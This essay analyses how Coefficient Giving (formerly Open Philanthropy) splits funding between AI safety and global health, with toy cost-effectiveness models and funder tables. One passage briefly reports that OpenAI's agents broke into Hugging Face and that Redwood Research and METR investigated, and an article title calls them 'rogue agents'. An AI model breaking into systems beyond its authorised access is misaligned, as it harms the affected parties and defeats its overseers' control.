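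Diversification did not guarantee early action on every cause. Open Philanthropy identified lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it waited for more data. Tuna regrets the delay because lead does permanent harm to children. Open Philanthropy had begun funding AI safety on much weaker evidence, which suggests that a determined advocate inside the organisation mattered as well as a share of the budget.

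The survival of large global health and animal welfare programmes is the strongest sign that the policy still makes a difference. A funder that judged everything by its effect on the far future would have little reason to give GiveWell $1 billion. But Tuna's preferences could also explain much of this, because she says she cares as much about global health as before. The published record cannot separate the effect of the policy from that of the donors' preferences, especially since the donors approve the budgets and chose advisers who favoured diversification.

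### What acting on one credence might have done

Estimating the policy's effect requires assuming what the funder would have done without it. The rough estimate below is for a funder who has $1 billion, about the total for 2025, and can spend it only on malaria nets and AI safety research. This funder acts on a single credence in catastrophe and divides the money to do the most good. The estimate uses the values from the invented example and the assumption that ten times the money does twice the good.

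| Credence the funder acts on | Spending on AI if only people now alive count | Spending on AI if future generations count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12%, the sceptical group's figure | $1.3 million | Almost everything |
| 5%, the expert panel's median | $210 million | Almost everything |
| 20%, the concerned group's figure | $660 million | Almost everything |

Coefficient Giving's actual AI spending in 2025 was $351 million. In this simple model, a funder who counted only people now alive would choose that amount at a credence of about 8%. Ordinary concern for people now alive could therefore justify the spending, provided the research is as effective as the example assumes. This does not mean that anyone at Coefficient Giving holds that credence.

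The second column matters more for judging the policy. In 2018 Karnofsky thought there was easily more than a 10% chance that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times as highly as a simple count of lives saved today would suggest. A 10% chance of a trillionfold multiplier gives an expected multiplier of 100 billion, which would have outweighed every other consideration. Open Philanthropy thought using one measure for all grants would probably have meant going "all-in" on something very similar to long-termism.

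Diversification led Open Philanthropy to spend more on AI than a sceptic would have, but less than a committed long-termist would have. The shortfall relative to the long-termist was probably small at first. In 2017 a committed long-termist might also have spent only tens of millions of dollars on AI, because the field was too small to absorb more. They would have saved the rest, and GiveWell's charities would not have received their $90 million.

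The effect would have been much larger by 2025. If a long-termist funder had divided $1 billion between AI and biosecurity in the same ratio as Coefficient Giving did, AI would have received about $840 million. That estimate is probably too high, since Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its AI grants more than anything else. A long-termist funder with the same staff might have spent only somewhat more than $351 million and saved the difference.

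### "A low probability, but a really big outcome"

In September 2026, Berger told Smith that the early interest in AI was justified because the outcome would be really big, even though the probability was low. Cluster thinking is supposed to restrain this kind of argument.

Berger did not tell Smith which probability he was calling low. In 2016 Karnofsky had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, "with moderate robustness", in a passage that Berger later quoted. A 10% chance is far higher than the tiny chances in Pascal's mugging. The chance of a catastrophe was lower, because transformative AI might turn out well. If it had a one in ten chance of causing the catastrophe in the invented example, the overall chance would be 1%, and the research grant would be worth 80 lives, against 1,000 for the nets. The outcome would have to be more than 12.5 times as large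 for the research to come out ahead. Under these assumptions, Berger's argument does depend on a very large outcome, such as the loss of future generations.

The argument from the size of the stakes is easier to defend as a reason for starting work on AI than as a reason for a particular budget. Berger said that the stakes justified "attention", and the first grant was only $1.2 million. Karnofsky's version of cluster thinking allows a funder to explore a promising but uncertain idea if it does not interfere with better bets. Once AI had a place in the portfolio, diversification limited how much the argument could affect other causes, however large the possible outcome was. AI received 17% of the money in 2017.

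Berger had also doubted the decision at the time, and he was describing it to Smith after ten years in which AI had become far more capable. He said that the early bets now look quite prescient. They do, about the speed of AI progress and the need for people who can investigate AI systems. In 2026 OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to analyse how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. This is a benefit of having funded the field early, but it gives us much less evidence about the probability of a catastrophe or whether the grants have reduced it.

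### Looking beyond the last dollar

Berger's March 2026 letter also describes a change in how Coefficient Giving thinks about budgets. It had usually taken what he calls a "marginalist" approach, trying to make the last dollar spent on each programme do equal good within a cause, and sometimes across causes.

Berger does not reject this reasoning. He says the organisation still has too little money for all its opportunities, and some budget decisions still give one worldview money at another's expense. But nearly every fund had a larger budget in 2026, and he wanted staff to spend more time on ambitious projects. Many of the best grants had been far better than the weakest grant the organisation was willing to make, and often they became possible only after a grantmaker had found a founder or helped to create an organisation.

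Suppose a grantmaker has time either to review ten ordinary grants of $1 million each or to help start one new organisation. Each dollar of the ordinary grants does 1.1 units of good, compared with 1 unit elsewhere, so the ten grants add 1 million units. The new organisation has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, it can use $5 million to do 4 units of good per dollar, which is 15 million units more than the money would do elsewhere. The expected gain is 3 million units, three times the gain from the ordinary grants. A funder who considers only where to give the last dollar could miss this opportunity, because the new organisation is not yet asking for money.

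One of Berger's examples is ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains people for careers in AI safety. Open Philanthropy first funded it in 2019, with a $250,000 grant, when it was a student side project. The first group had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. It now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger chose MATS after it had succeeded, so it is not evidence of how often such bets succeed, but it does show that a grant's initial size may be a poor guide to its value.

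Comparing last dollars is still useful, and Coefficient Giving continues to do it in global health. When it raised its commitment to GiveWell, it halved the standard for its global health and wellbeing grants, so a health grant now had to save a year of healthy life for every $100 instead of every $50. In GiveWell's units, Coefficient Giving calculated that the new standard was 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark. GiveWell's own threshold was 6 times the benchmark, so moving money to GiveWell would bring the two standards closer. Berger also saw GiveWell's safer grants as a modestly useful extra form of worldview diversification. Otis Reid, who leads the organisation's global health and wellbeing work, thought the comparison of standards already covered this.

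Nobody has published a similar conversion between global health and AI safety. While budgets are growing, funders can easily avoid the question by giving more to both, but money spent on AI safety still cannot buy malaria nets. The lack of an agreed exchange rate will be more noticeable if budgets start to fall.

Forecasts about AI now also affect the global health budget. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less charity, which is a reason to spend global health money sooner. Berger and Reid, who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, considered this a secondary reason for the $1 billion. Using the same forecast in every bucket is sensible when the disagreement is about facts. But having two buckets does not protect against a wrong forecast,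 because the funder may then spend too early on both AI safety and global health.

### One funder and a whole field

Coefficient Giving's other causes protect its overall impact if its views on AI prove wrong, but they do little to protect an AI safety organisation that depends on its funding. If Coefficient Giving lost confidence in AI safety, it could move the money to malaria nets and still do a great deal of good, while the organisation might have to close.

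The *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives best guesses for what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | Nothing | $250 million |
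| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

With the smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving supplied almost three quarters of the money in 2025 and expected to supply about 56% in 2026. Halving its AI grants would have cut this funding by more than a third in 2025 and by about 28% in 2026. The figures include some money twice, because these funders sometimes give to each other, and they exclude safety spending by AI companies and governments.

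The field has already lost one large funder suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The exchange went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later donations had to return them.

Coefficient Giving says in *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that it wants global health to become less dependent on any single funder, "including us", partly to allow more independent judgment and reduce groupthink. The argument is stronger for AI safety, where one organisation still provides most of the philanthropic money, than for global health, which already has the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and many other large funders.

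### What new AI wealth would change

The dependence may lessen if people who became rich from AI give much of their money away. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% a year, they would give $37 billion. Berger told Smith that this was equal to four or five Gates Foundations, but less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

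Much of this money depends on planned stock market listings by OpenAI and Anthropic, and on how much their owners give and to which causes. Coefficient Giving thinks future funding for global health is as likely to be much larger than it expects as it is to be low or zero. It is spending more now so that organisations will be ready to use larger sums later. If the money does not arrive, some of them will have hired staff they cannot afford to keep. Grants that cover two or three years, such as those for Redwood and Epoch, give organisations some time to adjust.

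New donors could also make AI safety funding less stable in one respect. An article on the technology news site TNW, *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, points out that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would increasingly depend on the value of those same companies. Suppose the field gets $1 billion from one funder whose wealth has nothing to do with AI and another $1 billion from ten funders who all own AI shares. If those shares lose half their value and the ten funders cut their giving in proportion, the field loses $500 million, as much as it would if a single owner of AI shares had been giving the second $1 billion.

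Ten funders would still offer some protection against one person's bad judgment if they judged grants differently. People who made their money at AI companies may know a lot about the technology and have similar opinions about its dangers. They may also find it awkward to pay for criticism of companies they founded or worked for. Berger told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", but Smith describes it as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. If so, the field could gain many donors while the same grantmakers still chose most of the grants.
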